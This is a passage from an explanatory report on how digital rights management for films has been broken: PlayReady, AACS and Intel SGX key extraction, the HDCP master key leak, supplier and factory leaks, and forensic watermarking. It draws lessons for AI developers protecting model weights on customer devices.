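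This was possible because all PlayReady certificates come from one authority, which Microsoft owns, according to its *PlayReady Certificates and Certificate Authority*. The certificates of the PC and the boxes led back to the same root key. The server evidently checked that the certificate was genuine but not that it belonged to a Canal+ box. Microsoft reasonably argues that it cannot know which devices each of its several hundred licensees wants to serve. But if a server accepts every genuine client by default, an identity stolen from one kind of device can be used on services meant for another, and revoking the first stolen identity achieves little.

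### The attack on Windows

Gowdiak had obtained the Windows identity in a second project, which took nine months. Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP* says he extracted content keys and the PC's own PlayReady keys.

The content keys were exposed in memory for a short time with only a weak disguise, and the white-box code that should have hidden them during the rest of the film was also flawed. Process isolation did not prevent the keys from being exposed. On one Windows 11 PC, he found the media process running without protection.

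The PC's own keys were more valuable to an attacker, because a program outside the Protected Media Path could use them to impersonate the PC and to request and open licenses.

Gowdiak tested five services and published different evidence for each.

| Service | What he published | Stated validity of its keys |
|---|---|---|
| Canal+ Online | A film downloaded and decrypted in 1080p | 1 month |
| Netflix | Extraction of a content key | 10 hours |
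| Amazon Prime Video | Use of the PC's extracted identity | Unknown |
| HBO Max | Decryption of a license | 6 hours |
| SkyShowtime | A sample content key | Unknown |

The licenses' short validity periods offered less protection than it might seem, because when he requested licenses for the same films again weeks later, they contained the same content keys.

He also published a mathematical check for all five services. Each PlayReady license ends with a tag, which the server computes from the license and a signature key, k:

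tag = CMAC(k, license).

The server sends the signature key, k, in the same encrypted part of the license as the content key. Gowdiak extracted what he believed to be k, computed the tag himself and got the same result as the server. A wrong key would almost never produce a matching tag, so if he reported the results accurately, he had the right k and almost certainly the content key too.

None of the services publicly confirmed this. Amazon told SecurityWeek that it had referred the research to Microsoft and had no evidence of anyone misusing the technique against Prime Video, but it would not say whether the key published for its service was real. The others did not reply. Microsoft acknowledged a problem but did not confirm everything Gowdiak claimed. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft DRM Hack Could Allow Movie Downloads From Popular Streaming Services*, Microsoft said it knew of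 "an issue impacting a subset of content" with software protection and was working on it with its partners.

### What remains in dispute

Microsoft asked for the technical details in April 2024 and said they might qualify for a reward. Gowdiak refused to submit them through Microsoft's reporting program, which he thought would take his intellectual property without guaranteeing payment, and asked for a commercial agreement instead. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft DRM Hacking Raises Questions on Vulnerability Disclosures* quotes Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, who sympathized with him but thought that offering to sell the rest of the research began to "sound a lot like extortion".

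In November 2024 Gowdiak gave Microsoft his complete research, including his tools, free of charge. He published a technical description on 3 December and later told Microsoft that he did not plan to release the tools. Until November, Microsoft had to find the flaws from a brief public description, which makes it harder to blame the company for not fixing them before then but does little to excuse it for the period since.

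It is unclear what Microsoft has fixed. Axinom's *PlayReady API* records a security update to the PlayReady server software on 26 October 2024 but does not describe the problem. Gowdiak's attacks on Windows still worked on 19 November. He stopped following Microsoft's fixes in March 2025, and his list of tested systems includes no later version of Windows 11. But in April 2026 he found that the weak disguise for content keys was unchanged on a fully updated Windows 10 PC.

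### Leaked code and certificates

Warbird's obfuscation is useful only if outsiders lack the original code. On 11 June 2024, a Microsoft engineer reporting a crash in the Apple TV app attached a 771-megabyte file to a post on a public forum. Security Explorations says the file contained more than 260 internal files related to PlayReady, from which Gowdiak could build a version of the Windows library without Warbird's protection. He reported the leak the next day. Microsoft removed the post within 12 hours, but people could still download the file for about two weeks. Microsoft told him the leak did not count as a security vulnerability because the post was gone.

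Leaked device certificates are more immediately useful to pirates, because anyone who has a certificate and its private key can pass as the device without attacking it.

On 17 December 2024, Microsoft (2024) asked GitHub to remove repositories whose names referred to SL2000. Microsoft described their contents in its notice as part of PlayReady and useful for piracy, but did not say they were certificates. In mid-2025, someone published certificates for both SL2000 and SL3000 on GitHub. TorrentFreak's *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions* reports that Microsoft had GitHub remove the SL3000 certificates and two copies of the repository. Microsoft did not mention the SL2000 certificates in that request, and they were still online on 30 July.

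TorrentFreak found the omission curious. One possible explanation is that SL2000 certificates were too easy to replace. Gowdiak had reported that Microsoft's activation service, which issues identities to Windows PCs, did not properly check the hardware details it received. The service had given him a certificate for an invented PC, and he found no limit on how many he could request. If this was still true in 2025, removing a list of old certificates would have achieved little.

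Amazon suspended the accounts of people who used the leaked certificates. This partly contradicts Gowdiak's claim that neither Microsoft nor the streaming services could detect a stolen identity. A service can look for certificates that appear on a public list, but one that a pirate keeps private would be harder to detect, especially since Gowdiak found that the unique identifier field in Windows clients' certificates was blank.

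### Why a PC is harder to protect than a phone

An owner who unlocks an Android phone to gain full control may lose Widevine L1, but a PC's owner is usually its administrator from the start and can install drivers and inspect running programs. Windows can't treat these abilities as signs of tampering, because programmers and companies need them for ordinary work.

PCs also vary more. One company may make the processor, another the graphics card and a third the motherboard, and the owner can replace parts later. Windows has to run on all these combinations, so Microsoft cannot assume that a PC has any particular protected hardware. For example, Intel's enclaves, the subject of the next section, were never available on PCs with another company's processor.

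Old PCs also remain in use for years. Security Explorations put Windows 10's worldwide market share at 69% in March 2024, partly because many PCs lacked the TPM 2.0 security chip that Windows 11 requires. Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 in October 2025, but has since extended free updates through October 2027, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The updates protect owners from criminal attacks over the internet, but they also make it easier to keep using PCs that have only software DRM. On those PCs, film studios are mainly concerned about attacks by the owner.

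### What hardware protection changes

On a PC, SL3000 uses the graphics processor's hardware DRM path. The keys and the decrypted film stay in protected hardware, so taking control of the Windows media process should no longer reveal them.

DoveRunner's *Supporting PlayReady SL3000 on Windows Chrome* describes SL3000 as historically available only in Edge. Fora Soft says Chrome added support in version 140, released in September 2025, and that this support requires Windows 11, an x64 processor and a compatible graphics processor. Firefox does not support PlayReady at all.

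None of the five services required hardware DRM, however, so Gowdiak could turn it off on PCs that supported it and attack them as he did older PCs. An AI developer would create the same weakness if its program used protected hardware where available but ran the same model in ordinary memory on other devices, because an attacker could switch the protection off.

A service can prevent this downgrade by giving certain keys only to SL3000 clients, as the studios demand for 4K. Doing the same for 1080p would protect many more films, but subscribers who use Firefox, an older PC or Chrome on Windows 10 would have to watch in lower quality.

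## Ultra HD Blu-ray and Intel's SGX enclaves

The streaming services that Gowdiak tested all sent films to PCs without requiring hardware protection. The companies behind Ultra HD Blu-ray, the 4K disc format that appeared in 2015, were stricter because of their experience with ordinary Blu-ray. They licensed PC software to play the discs only if hardware protected the film, which in practice meant SGX, a TEE that Intel built into its processors.

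### How a disc can exclude a player

Blu-ray and its failed rival, HD DVD, use a scheme called AACS (Advanced Access Content System). The consortium that runs it includes Disney, Warner Bros., Sony, Intel and Microsoft. A disc player might never connect to the internet, so AACS can't rely on a license server to refuse it a key and instead uses data stored on the disc to do so.

CSS, the DVD scheme, had no revocation, and all players of a model shared the same key. After programmers broke it in 1999, they could copy new DVDs as easily as old ones, and the industry could not stop them.

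AACS gives each player its own set of keys. It assigns each player to an end point of a binary tree, a diagram that starts from one point and splits in two at every level. A tree that splits 22 times has room for 2²², or about 4.2 million, players. Each disc contains a media key block, which holds several encrypted copies of the disc's media key, each for a different group of players. Every player that the consortium hasn't revoked can decrypt one of these copies.

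Each group consists of all the players below one point in the tree, except those below a second, lower point. If there are eight players, the disc needs one entry to exclude player 3, covering everyone else. It needs two entries to exclude players 3 and 6, one for players 1 to 4 except 3 and one for players 5 to 8 except 6. In general, excluding r players takes at most 2r − 1 entries. Excluding 45 players would take at most 89 entries, or about 1.4 kilobytes if each is 16 bytes long. A separate entry for each of 4.2 million permitted players would take up 67 megabytes.

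A player belongs to far too many groups to store a key for each. Instead it stores a smaller number of secrets called labels and computes the group keys from them. A one-way function, G, turns each label into three results:

G(label) = (label for the left branch, group key, label for the right branch).

The player can apply G repeatedly to work down the tree, but it cannot work up. It has labels only for branches that lead away from its own position, so it can compute the key for any group it belongs to but not for a group that excludes it.

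A player h levels below the top needs h labels for groups that start at the top, h − 1 for groups that start one level down, and so on:

h + (h − 1) + … + 1 = h(h + 1)/2.

For h = 22, this comes to 253. *SoK*, a 2022 study of SGX by Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, found exactly 253 of these keys in PowerDVD, CyberLink's PC player.

To decrypt the film, the player must combine the media key with a volume ID, a number that a factory puts on the disc with special equipment and that an ordinary disc burner can't copy. The drive gives the volume ID only to software that has a certificate from the consortium. Playing a film therefore requires an original disc and a licensed player that the consortium has not revoked.

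### The keys published in 2007

In December 2006 a programmer calling himself muslix64 published a program that decrypted HD DVDs if the user supplied the keys. Other people soon found keys in the memory of player software on PCs. On 13 February 2007 somebody published a group key for the first version of the media key block. People could use it to decrypt every AACS disc released up to then.

Anyone could type such a short key into a comment. The consortium sent takedown notices under the DMCA. The administrators of Wikipedia and Digg, a popular news-sharing site, tried to remove the key from their pages but eventually gave up.

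On 16 April, 62 days after the key appeared, the consortium announced that it had revoked the keys of PowerDVD and a competing player, WinDVD. Owners of either player had to install an update to watch new discs. The first discs with a new media key block went on sale on 22 May, but people had broken that version on 17 May. Somebody posted its key publicly on 23 May.

Later versions lasted for varying lengths of time.

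| Version of the media key block | First discs | Publicly broken | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | 301 |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | −5 |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | 0 |
| 9 | About 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | About 198 |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 179 |

The longer gaps for versions 9 and 12 may be misleading. A commercial copying program was the first to open versions 7 and 8, while the dates for versions 9 and 12 come from hobbyists on a public forum. Someone may have broken versions 9 and 12 earlier without publishing the keys.

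The tree worked as intended, since the consortium could exclude a compromised player without affecting others. But a PC player had to have its keys in memory to play a disc, so each update gave attackers a new key to find. The abstract of *Full AACSess*, a 2023 Chaos Computer Club talk, describes a cat-and-mouse game in which people regularly extracted new keys from sources such as software updates and the PlayStation 3's firmware.

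Revocation was also slow compared with the attacks. Suppose attackers take E days to find each new key, and the consortium takes R days to get discs with a replacement into shops. A secret key then protects the latest discs for only this share of the time:

E / (E + R).

In 2007, R was 98 days, from the publication of the first key to the sale of discs with the new media key block. Even if attackers had needed five days after each release, the latest discs would have been secure only about 5% of the time. Revocation could not protect discs already sold, because nobody could change the block on them.

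### Why PCs needed SGX

The consortium changed its approach for Ultra HD Blu-ray. It kept the specification of the new version, AACS2, secret and required companies that used it to sign strict confidentiality agreements. It also required stronger protection on PCs. In October 2021 a moderator on CyberLink's forum wrote that licensed software had to use a hardware-enforced method to protect the video, and that SGX was the only one available.

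Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in its sixth-generation Core processors in 2015, the same year that Ultra HD Blu-ray appeared, according to Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs*. A program can use SGX to put its most sensitive code and data in an enclave, an area of memory that the rest of the computer cannot read. Yarom's *SGAxe* explains that the processor encrypts the enclave's memory and attaches a code that reveals any changes. Even someone who controls Windows should be unable to read the enclave's contents.

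This made it possible to ship PowerDVD without any AACS2 keys. Older PC players had contained their keys, so attackers could look for them as soon as they had a copy of the program. PowerDVD instead had to download its AACS2 keys from CyberLink's server, which first used remote attestation to check the player. Van Schaik and colleagues describe the process:

1. The processor computes a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the code and data initially loaded into PowerDVD's enclave.
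2. A separate enclave made by Intel signs the hash with the processor's attestation key, which Intel supplied.
3. PowerDVD sends the signed statement to CyberLink's server, which passes it to Intel.
4. Intel checks the signature and tells CyberLink whether the processor has any known security problems.
5. If CyberLink accepts the answer, its server sends the AACS2 keys in a form that only the enclave can decrypt.

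An altered player would have a different hash, and a program that imitated SGX would have no valid attestation key. An AI developer could use the same process to send the key to its weights only to an approved program on genuine hardware. But the check is useful only if the attestation keys stay secret and the server rejects processors from which attackers can extract them.

### Why SGX patches arrived late

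Van Schaik and colleagues surveyed attacks on SGX and found that researchers had repeatedly discovered ways to read an enclave's memory or keys. An enclave's developer could prevent some of these attacks by writing more careful code, but others exploited flaws in the processor itself, which only Intel could fix.

Intel fixes such flaws by changing the processor's microcode, the low-level instructions that control it. Windows can install ordinary microcode updates, but SGX is meant to be secure even if an attacker controls Windows. Intel therefore had to distribute SGX updates through the makers of PCs and motherboards, as part of the BIOS, the software that starts the computer. A failed BIOS update can damage the motherboard, so manufacturers have to test each update carefully, and owners often have to install updates by hand.

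The researchers collected BIOS updates from six manufacturers and searched them for fixes to six major SGX flaws. HP was the fastest, with a median delay of 25 days after a flaw became public, and Lenovo was the slowest, with 125 days. The median across the manufacturers was 52 days. These figures are optimistic because they leave out products that never received a fix. They also measure when an update became available, not when owners installed it. The researchers could not count how many owners had installed the updates, but suspected that many had not.

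Developers fix flaws in ordinary software much sooner. Van Schaik and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that developers had a fix ready for 78.8% of known flaws by the time they became public.

When Intel reports that a processor is out of date, a company using SGX has to decide whether to accept that processor. If the company refuses, customers may be unable to use a product they have paid for until their PC's manufacturer releases an update, which may never happen. If it accepts, anyone can use a known flaw to get at the company's secrets.

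### What the researchers got from PowerDVD

CyberLink accepted outdated processors. Van Schaik and colleagues extracted the attestation key from an unpatched laptop processor using Foreshadow, an attack on SGX known since 2018. With this key, they could make a program running outside SGX appear to be a genuine PowerDVD enclave, and CyberLink's server sent it AACS2 keys.

The researchers used the keys to play an Ultra HD Blu-ray disc on a Linux computer without SGX support. They also described how someone might completely remove a film's encryption. The evidence is strong because they demonstrated the whole attack up to playback and worked with CyberLink before publishing.

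The keys also gave the researchers access to the secret AACS2 code, which let them write the first public specification of the scheme. They then found that CyberLink had included nearly identical code in PowerDVD without encrypting it, probably in a test component it had forgotten to remove. They thought AACS2 itself was well designed and attributed its defeat to its reliance on SGX.

Someone may have extracted PowerDVD keys before the researchers did. They compared the media key blocks on different discs and found that the consortium had revoked 45 positions in the tree, in nine small ranges, between versions 61 and 70. Three of those ranges were in the part of the tree assigned to PowerDVD. The blocks do not show why, but leaked keys are a plausible reason.

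The researchers expected CyberLink to keep accepting outdated processors, because it could hardly require ordinary film viewers to keep updating their BIOS. They recommended dividing PowerDVD's users into small groups with different keys and using a feature of AACS2 called traitor tracing. A disc can contain several versions of short parts of a film, each encrypted with a different key. The versions in a pirated copy show which group's keys the pirate used, so the consortium can revoke those keys for future discs.

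Intel's system for revoking processors would have handled many leaks poorly. To protect privacy, an attestation signature proves that a processor belongs to a group without identifying the processor. If Intel suspects a signature but does not have the key that made it, every processor in the group must prove that it did not create that signature. Van Schaik and colleagues measured about 5 milliseconds of extra work for each suspect signature, so with 720,000 suspect signatures, each attestation would take an hour. They estimated that an attacker could cause this for $36 million by buying 720,000 cheap processors.

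### One secret in every enclave

The second case in the same study is closer to an AI developer's situation. Secret Network is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions kept on many computers, that uses SGX to keep transactions private. Each computer that joined received the same master secret inside its enclave. Anyone with that secret could decrypt every private transaction since the network began.

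In August 2022 researchers disclosed a new flaw that exposed SGX's secrets on some processors. Two months later, Intel's attestation service still reported affected machines as trusted, because Intel gives manufacturers time to distribute updates before it rejects unpatched machines. Van Schaik and colleagues bought a server with a vulnerable processor, connected it to Secret Network and extracted the master secret. Secret Network was exposed even though it had relied on Intel's service to decide which machines to trust, whereas CyberLink had knowingly accepted out-of-date machines.

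Secret Network stopped new computers from joining on 4 October 2022, three days after the researchers contacted its developers. According to the study's website, SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the developers estimated that about 4% of the computers already registered were potentially vulnerable. Nobody could tell whether an owner of one of these computers had already copied the secret. An owner could also save the encrypted secret and extract it later without reconnecting to the network. The developers planned to change the secret, but this would protect only future transactions.

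Identical model weights on every device would create the same problem, because an attacker could save the encrypted model on a vulnerable machine and extract it later.

### Intel removes SGX from consumer processors

Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors starting with the 11th-generation Core chips. gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022) reports that the datasheets for the 11th- and 12th-generation desktop processors list SGX as deprecated. Intel confirmed in a support article, last reviewed in April 2022, that PCs with these or newer processors could not play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs.

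The security flaws alone do not explain why Intel dropped SGX from consumer chips. *After deprecation, Intel's SGX technology is still messing with users' security* (Maruccia, 2023) reports that Intel kept developing SGX for its Xeon server processors. Disc playback may have mattered too little to Intel to justify keeping SGX in every consumer chip.

Someone who already owned a suitable disc drive, PowerDVD and a collection of films could therefore buy a faster PC and find that it would not play the films. CyberLink's *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* advises customers to keep using 7th- to 10th-generation processors. This advice was not entirely reliable, because Intel recommended against using SGX on its 10th-generation Comet Lake processors, according to Dell's *PowerDVD Unable to Play UHD BD Video*.

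Owners of older PCs could also lose SGX support by installing a new version of Windows or Intel's drivers, so CyberLink told customers to check before updating. It also recommended staying on Windows 10 to avoid driver problems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alder Lake Systems Can't Play UHD Blu-rays*. PowerDVD's customers therefore had a reason to avoid updates, even though late updates had made SGX unsafe for PowerDVD.

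CyberLink then announced that after October 2023 it would end Ultra HD Blu-ray playback in PowerDVD 22 and PowerDVD 365, along with the online authentication that playback required. Whatever_gong82 dates the version that removed the feature to 25 January 2024 in a Tom's Hardware forum post, *If you own PowerDVD 22 Ultra, Cyberlink has removed 4K UHD Blu-ray*. PowerDVD had been the only PC software licensed to play these discs, so its customers had no licensed alternative.

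Intel shut down the attestation service for its older consumer processors on 2 April 2025, according to its *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*. PowerDVD had used this kind of attestation to obtain its keys. An old copy that still had its keys might have continued to work, but a new installation would have needed another way to prove it was genuine.

Standalone disc players were unaffected, and so was anyone who could decrypt the discs without SGX. By 2024, a PC owner with a legally purchased disc could be worse off than someone with a pirated copy, which would play on any reasonably fast computer.

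### Depending on one chip maker

Intel could remove SGX without the agreement of CyberLink, the film studios or disc buyers. CyberLink's license required hardware protection and no other PC hardware qualified, so it could not replace SGX with software. PlayReady's hardware level depends less on any one company because it can use protected hardware in graphics processors from several manufacturers.

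An AI developer that relied on a single hardware feature would have some time to react if the chip maker dropped it, because existing devices would still have the feature. Suppose customers replace 20% of their PCs each year, and none of the new PCs has it. The share of PCs that can still run the model after n years is

0.8ⁿ.

This falls to 51% after three years and 33% after five. The developer would have to stop serving a growing number of customers, move to another kind of hardware, or send the model to PCs with weaker protection.

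Changing the protection would be easier for a model than for a disc, because a developer can re-encrypt the weights for a different TEE and send them over the internet, whereas a disc can't be updated once it is sold. But customers' devices must have the new TEE, and it must run the model at a useful speed. To avoid CyberLink's position, a developer would need to support at least two kinds of protected hardware before losing one of them, though attackers could then target the weakest.

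## How films leak without anyone breaking the DRM

Ultra HD Blu-ray's licensing rules strictly limited where on a PC a film could be decrypted, but every film also exists unencrypted elsewhere. The studio and its suppliers work on it before anyone packages it for sale, and a screen has to display it afterwards. People can copy it at either point without attacking the DRM on customers' devices. They can also pay for a subscription and pass on what they receive.

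### Before release

Many companies handle a film or series before the public sees it. Translators need the dialogue, dubbing studios need the picture so that actors can match the lip movements, and factories press the discs. They all have to be able to open the film, so keeping it from leaking depends on their security.

Much of Netflix's unreleased animation appeared online on 7 August 2024, including the first five episodes of the second season of *Arcane*, according to The Mary Sue's *What's Going On With This Big Netflix Leak?* The episodes leaked about three months before the November release date given in Netflix's *Watch the Arcane Season 2 Teaser* (2024). Cluley (2024), in *Hacker leaks upcoming episodes of Netflix shows online following security breach*, traces the episodes to Iyuno, a company that adapts programs for foreign markets. The footage was low-resolution, with timestamps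 and visible watermarks.

Netflix said in a statement quoted by BGR that one of its post-production partners had been compromised and that it was trying to get the footage taken down. It was still looking for a leaker in November. Hazra reports in *Netflix Subpoenas Discord in Investigation of Post-Production Partner Leaks* that a court ordered the chat service Discord to provide information about users who might be involved. Netflix's request concerned a picture from the unreleased second season of *Squid Game*.

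Leaks had come from suppliers before. Cluley recalls that unfinished episodes of *Doctor Who* leaked six weeks early in 2014 from a facility translating them for Latin America. After hackers obtained Netflix's *Orange Is the New Black*, Fortune (2017) pointed out that a company can secure its own systems and still depend on vendors that are easier to attack.

A film leaked earlier and in better quality in 2026. The Straits Times' *Man who allegedly leaked new Avatar* reports that someone posted part of *The Legend of Aang*, an animated film due in October, on X on 12 April. The whole film was online by the next day. Singapore police arrested a 26-year-old man, alleging that he had accessed a media server without permission and downloaded the film.

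It is still unclear whose security failed. *Paramount Is Now Investigating How Avatar, Legend of Aang* (Wilding, 2026) cites a Hollywood Reporter account that the first person to post clips had only a recording of the film, which suggests that his source could not simply download it. The version that spread was a high-quality file, possibly from a company that had worked on the film. According to Bleeding Cool's *Avatar*, Paramount ruled out its own systems, and Vision Media, which handles screenings for film awards, was investigating a possible breach. Nobody had officially found Vision Media at fault.

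GamesRadar+ reports that Paramount later moved the release of *Avatar Aang* from 9 October to 25 July. One animator quoted by Bleeding Cool thought an early leak did more harm than later piracy, because it came before the marketing and premieres that would have introduced the film to its audience.

Discs can leak from the factory. In September 2025 a Tennessee court sentenced Steven Hale, a former employee of a disc manufacturer. The US Department of Justice's *Employee at Multinational DVD Company Sentenced to Over Four Years Prison* describes how he stole hundreds of unreleased DVDs and Blu-rays between about February 2021 and March 2022 and sold them online. Somebody copied a stolen disc of *Spider-Man: No Way Home*, and the film was on the internet more than a month before the disc's release date.

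Making that copy did involve breaking DRM, because someone had to bypass the disc's encryption. But anyone able to do so could have copied the disc once it was in the shops, so the theft only made the copy possible earlier. Hale received 57 months in prison, although Slashdot's *Employee Who Leaked 'Spider-Man' Blu-ray Sentenced to Nearly 5 Years Prison* attributes only 21 months to copyright infringement and the longer total to a firearm charge.

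Sometimes the streaming service is the source of the leak. Franklin (2026) reports in *Film Buyers Fuming Over "Mutiny" Leak* that Amazon put all of *Mutiny* on Prime Video for at least several hours in August 2026, days before it was due in cinemas, apparently by mistake. DRM could not correct the mistake because the license server treated the film as on sale.

An AI developer also has to protect its model before shipping it. Encryption on customers' phones does not protect the unencrypted weights that the developer's engineers, cloud providers and hardware partners may need to use.

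### From the cable or the screen

Encryption has to end before the picture reaches the viewer, and a recorder placed after that point captures the same picture the viewer sees. The secure video path moves that point closer to the screen, but no DRM system can move it past the screen.

HDCP was supposed to protect films between the player and the television by encrypting the signal on the cable. In September 2010 someone anonymously posted its master key online. According to *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, a central authority used that key to compute each device's private key from its public key. When two devices connect, each combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both get the same key.

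This works because the master key is a symmetric table of numbers, M, and each private key is M multiplied by the public key. HDCP's table has 40 rows and 40 columns, but a small one shows the idea. Suppose M has the rows (3, 5) and (5, 2), the player's public key is (1, 2) and the television's is (3, 1). The player's private key is then (13, 9) and the television's is (14, 17). Each device multiplies its private key by the other's public key, number by number, and adds the results:

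player: 13 × 3 + 9 × 1 = 48

television: 14 × 1 + 17 × 2 = 48.

Someone who sees only the two public keys can't calculate 48. But because the arithmetic is so simple, anyone with the private keys of enough devices, about 40 for HDCP, can calculate M. Crosby and colleagues published this weakness in 2001, according to the Princeton post.

The Princeton post called HDCP "a dead letter, as far as security is concerned". Anyone who has HDCP's master key, M, can compute every device's private key, and so can decrypt the signal on any HDCP cable or build a recorder that passes as a licensed television. Revoking individual devices does little to stop them, because they can generate keys for new ones.

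Intel confirmed that the key was genuine but disagreed about the consequences. According to CBS News' *Intel*, the company said that using the key would mean putting it into a chip, which was difficult and costly, and that it could take legal action against anyone who sold such a device. Intel was probably right that established manufacturers would keep buying licenses. The cost of making a chip is weaker protection, because once one manufacturer has paid it, everyone else can buy the product.

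The first version of HDCP has a replacement, version 2. *Reposted* (2012), a cryptographer's analysis, describes version 2 as using standard encryption, unlike the first. A streaming service can require version 2 for its 4K films, but then older televisions can't show them in 4K.

The quality of a copy depends on where somebody made it.

| Where the copy comes from | What the pirate gets | What it loses |
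|---|---|---|
| A supplier | A working file | Anything from nothing to most of the detail, and the film may be unfinished |
| The stream, after decryption but before decoding | The service's own compressed film | Nothing |
| The cable to the screen | Every decoded frame | A little, because the pirate has to compress it again |
| A camera pointed at the screen | A picture of the picture | Sharpness, color and contrast, and in a cinema the sound may include the audience |

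Copying from the cable costs little quality, even though the pirate has to compress the film again. One measure of the damage is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and those of the copy. If the errors from the service's compression, E₁, and the pirate's, E₂, are independent, they add up:

total error = E₁ + E₂.

A pirate who accepts a larger file might keep E₂ to a quarter of E₁. The total error then rises by 25%, or about 1 decibel, which few viewers would notice. This fits Roudot and Sabt's finding that they could recompress frames taken from a browser with negligible loss.

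Recording a film as it plays gives a pirate the film itself, but recording a model's answers does not give anyone its weights. A competitor could still use the answers to train another model to imitate the first, which is called distillation.

### Through a paying account

In restreaming, someone watches with a valid account and sends the video to other people as it plays. The license server correctly issues a key, because the device is genuine and the account is paid. Limiting devices per account doesn't help, because restreaming uses only one device on the account, however many people watch the copy.

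In March 2023 a federal court in Philadelphia sentenced Bill Omar Carrasquillo to five and a half years in prison for running a business of this kind. He had fraudulently obtained cable accounts and resold the channels live to thousands of his own subscribers. He also pleaded guilty to circumventing access controls, so he had needed more than valid accounts.

Restreaming suits live sport best, because a match loses most of its value when it ends. Someone who wants a film would usually prefer a file, which they can keep and watch at any time.

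### Forensic watermarks

A forensic watermark is an invisible mark in a film that identifies the account or device a copy came from. It is useful only after somebody has copied the film, and it has to survive compression, resizing and preferably being filmed off a screen.

Streaming services can add one without making a separate copy of the film for each subscriber. The service prepares two versions of each segment, A and B, with differences too small to see, such as slight changes in brightness. Each account receives its own sequence of As and Bs. With n marked segments there are 2ⁿ possible sequences, so 20 segments are enough to distinguish

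2²⁰ = 1,048,576 accounts.

Storing both versions takes only twice as much space as storing one.

The service also has to stop subscribers from getting both versions of a segment. As in AACS2's traitor tracing, it can encrypt versions A and B with different keys and give each subscriber only one of the two keys. When a copy turns up online, the service checks which version of each segment it contains and looks up the account with that sequence. If each segment lasts six seconds, two minutes of the film are enough to identify the account.

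### When subscribers combine their copies

Two subscribers who work together can spoil this scheme. They can compare their copies to find the segments where one has A and the other has B. For each of those segments, they can use either version or blend the two to make the mark hard to read.

If the service assigned the sequences at random, the two copies differ in about 10 of the 20 segments. With 10 differences, the subscribers can make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different mixtures. Two of these are their own sequences. If the service has assigned every possible sequence to an account, the other 1,022 belong to innocent subscribers, who might be blamed.

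The mathematician Gábor Tardos published a solution in 2003. For each segment, the service secretly chooses a probability and gives each account version B with that probability. The method favors probabilities close to 0 or 1, so in many segments one of the two versions is rare. Sharing a rare version with a pirated copy is much stronger evidence against an account than sharing a common one.

The service gives every account a score for each segment. In a later version of Tardos's method, if q is the probability that an account received the version found in the pirated copy, the score is

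+√((1 − q)/q) if the account received that version,

−√(q/(1 − q)) if it did not.

If only 1% of accounts received the version, a match adds 9.95 and a mismatch subtracts 0.10. With these values, an innocent account scores zero on average, and its total over m segments is typically within about √m of zero.

The colluders do better than chance because they made the copy out of their own segments. If there are c of them, theory predicts an average total of about 2m/(πc) each when the group is large, however they mix their copies. The service can pick them out when this is at least z times the typical spread of innocent scores, where a higher z means fewer false accusations:

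2m/(πc) > z√m, which gives m > (πz/2)² × c².

The required number of segments therefore grows with the square of the number of colluders. Doubling the group halves each member's score, so the service needs four times as many segments.

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and wants less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of accusing anyone innocent. It needs a z of about 6.4, so m has to be roughly 100c².

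| Colluders | Marked segments needed | Viewing time at six seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 40 minutes |
| 3 | 900 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 5 | 2,500 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 10 | 10,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes |

A two-hour film could therefore expose three colluders but not four. Even three is optimistic, because at these code lengths a typical colluder has only about an even chance of scoring above the threshold, and some marks will be too damaged to read. Tardos proved that the length of any such code must grow at least with the square of the number of colluders. But each film a group leaks gives the service more evidence, so ten people who leak a whole series are easier to catch than ten who leak one film.

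### What tracing can do

Tracing works best against restreaming. If a service identifies the account ten minutes into a 90-minute football match and cuts it off, the pirate's customers miss the other 80 minutes and may not pay for the next match.

Tracing a leaked film can only prevent the next leak. The service can close the account, revoke the device and use the mark as evidence in court, but people can keep sharing the copy. The account may also be under a false name or belong to somebody whose password was stolen.

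Studios can mark the copies they send to suppliers too, so that a leak shows which supplier to investigate, but this works only if every copy is marked. GamesRadar+ describes the leaked *Aang* film as having no watermark. A factory presses identical discs, so a copied disc doesn't show who took it. TorrentFreak's *Employee Who Leaked ‘Spider-Man’ Blu-ray Sentenced to Nearly 5 Years Prison* reports that the source of the *Spider-Man* leak remained unknown until 2025, about three years after the film appeared online.

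### How much piracy comes from each route

Published figures mostly measure how much people pirate, not where the copies came from. MUSO, which sells piracy data and anti-piracy services to rights holders, counted about 216 billion visits to pirate sites in 2024, for everything from films to comics. Even if that count is accurate, it doesn't show whether a film was leaked by a supplier, recorded from a video cable or decrypted with an extracted key.

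The evidence about individual leaks is better, but it comes mainly from people with an interest in the answer. The Department of Justice, which prosecuted Hale, says that people downloaded *Spider-Man* tens of millions of times and that the copyright owner lost an estimated tens of millions of dollars, but it does not explain the estimate. The two figures imply a loss of about 10 cents to $10 per download, so whoever made the estimate probably assumed that most downloaders would not have bought the disc.

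For other leaks, the route is unknown. *Universal responds after The Odyssey leaks online amid record-breaking box office* (Cremona, 2026) reports that a high-quality copy of *The Odyssey* received millions of views on X in July 2026, just over a week after the film reached cinemas. Universal had the copy removed but did not say how it was made.

A fair comparison would also have to specify whether it counts leaked films or downloads. Suppose pirates use extracted keys to copy nine films, each of which gets a million downloads, while one film stolen from a disc factory gets 30 million. Extracted keys then account for 90% of the leaks but only 23% of the downloads. Neither figure would include restreaming, which may leave no file to download.

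The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that most films leak without anyone breaking the DRM. But the cases show that the earliest copies tend to come from suppliers and factories, because consumer DRM doesn't protect a film until it goes on sale.

### The dispute over what DRM is worth

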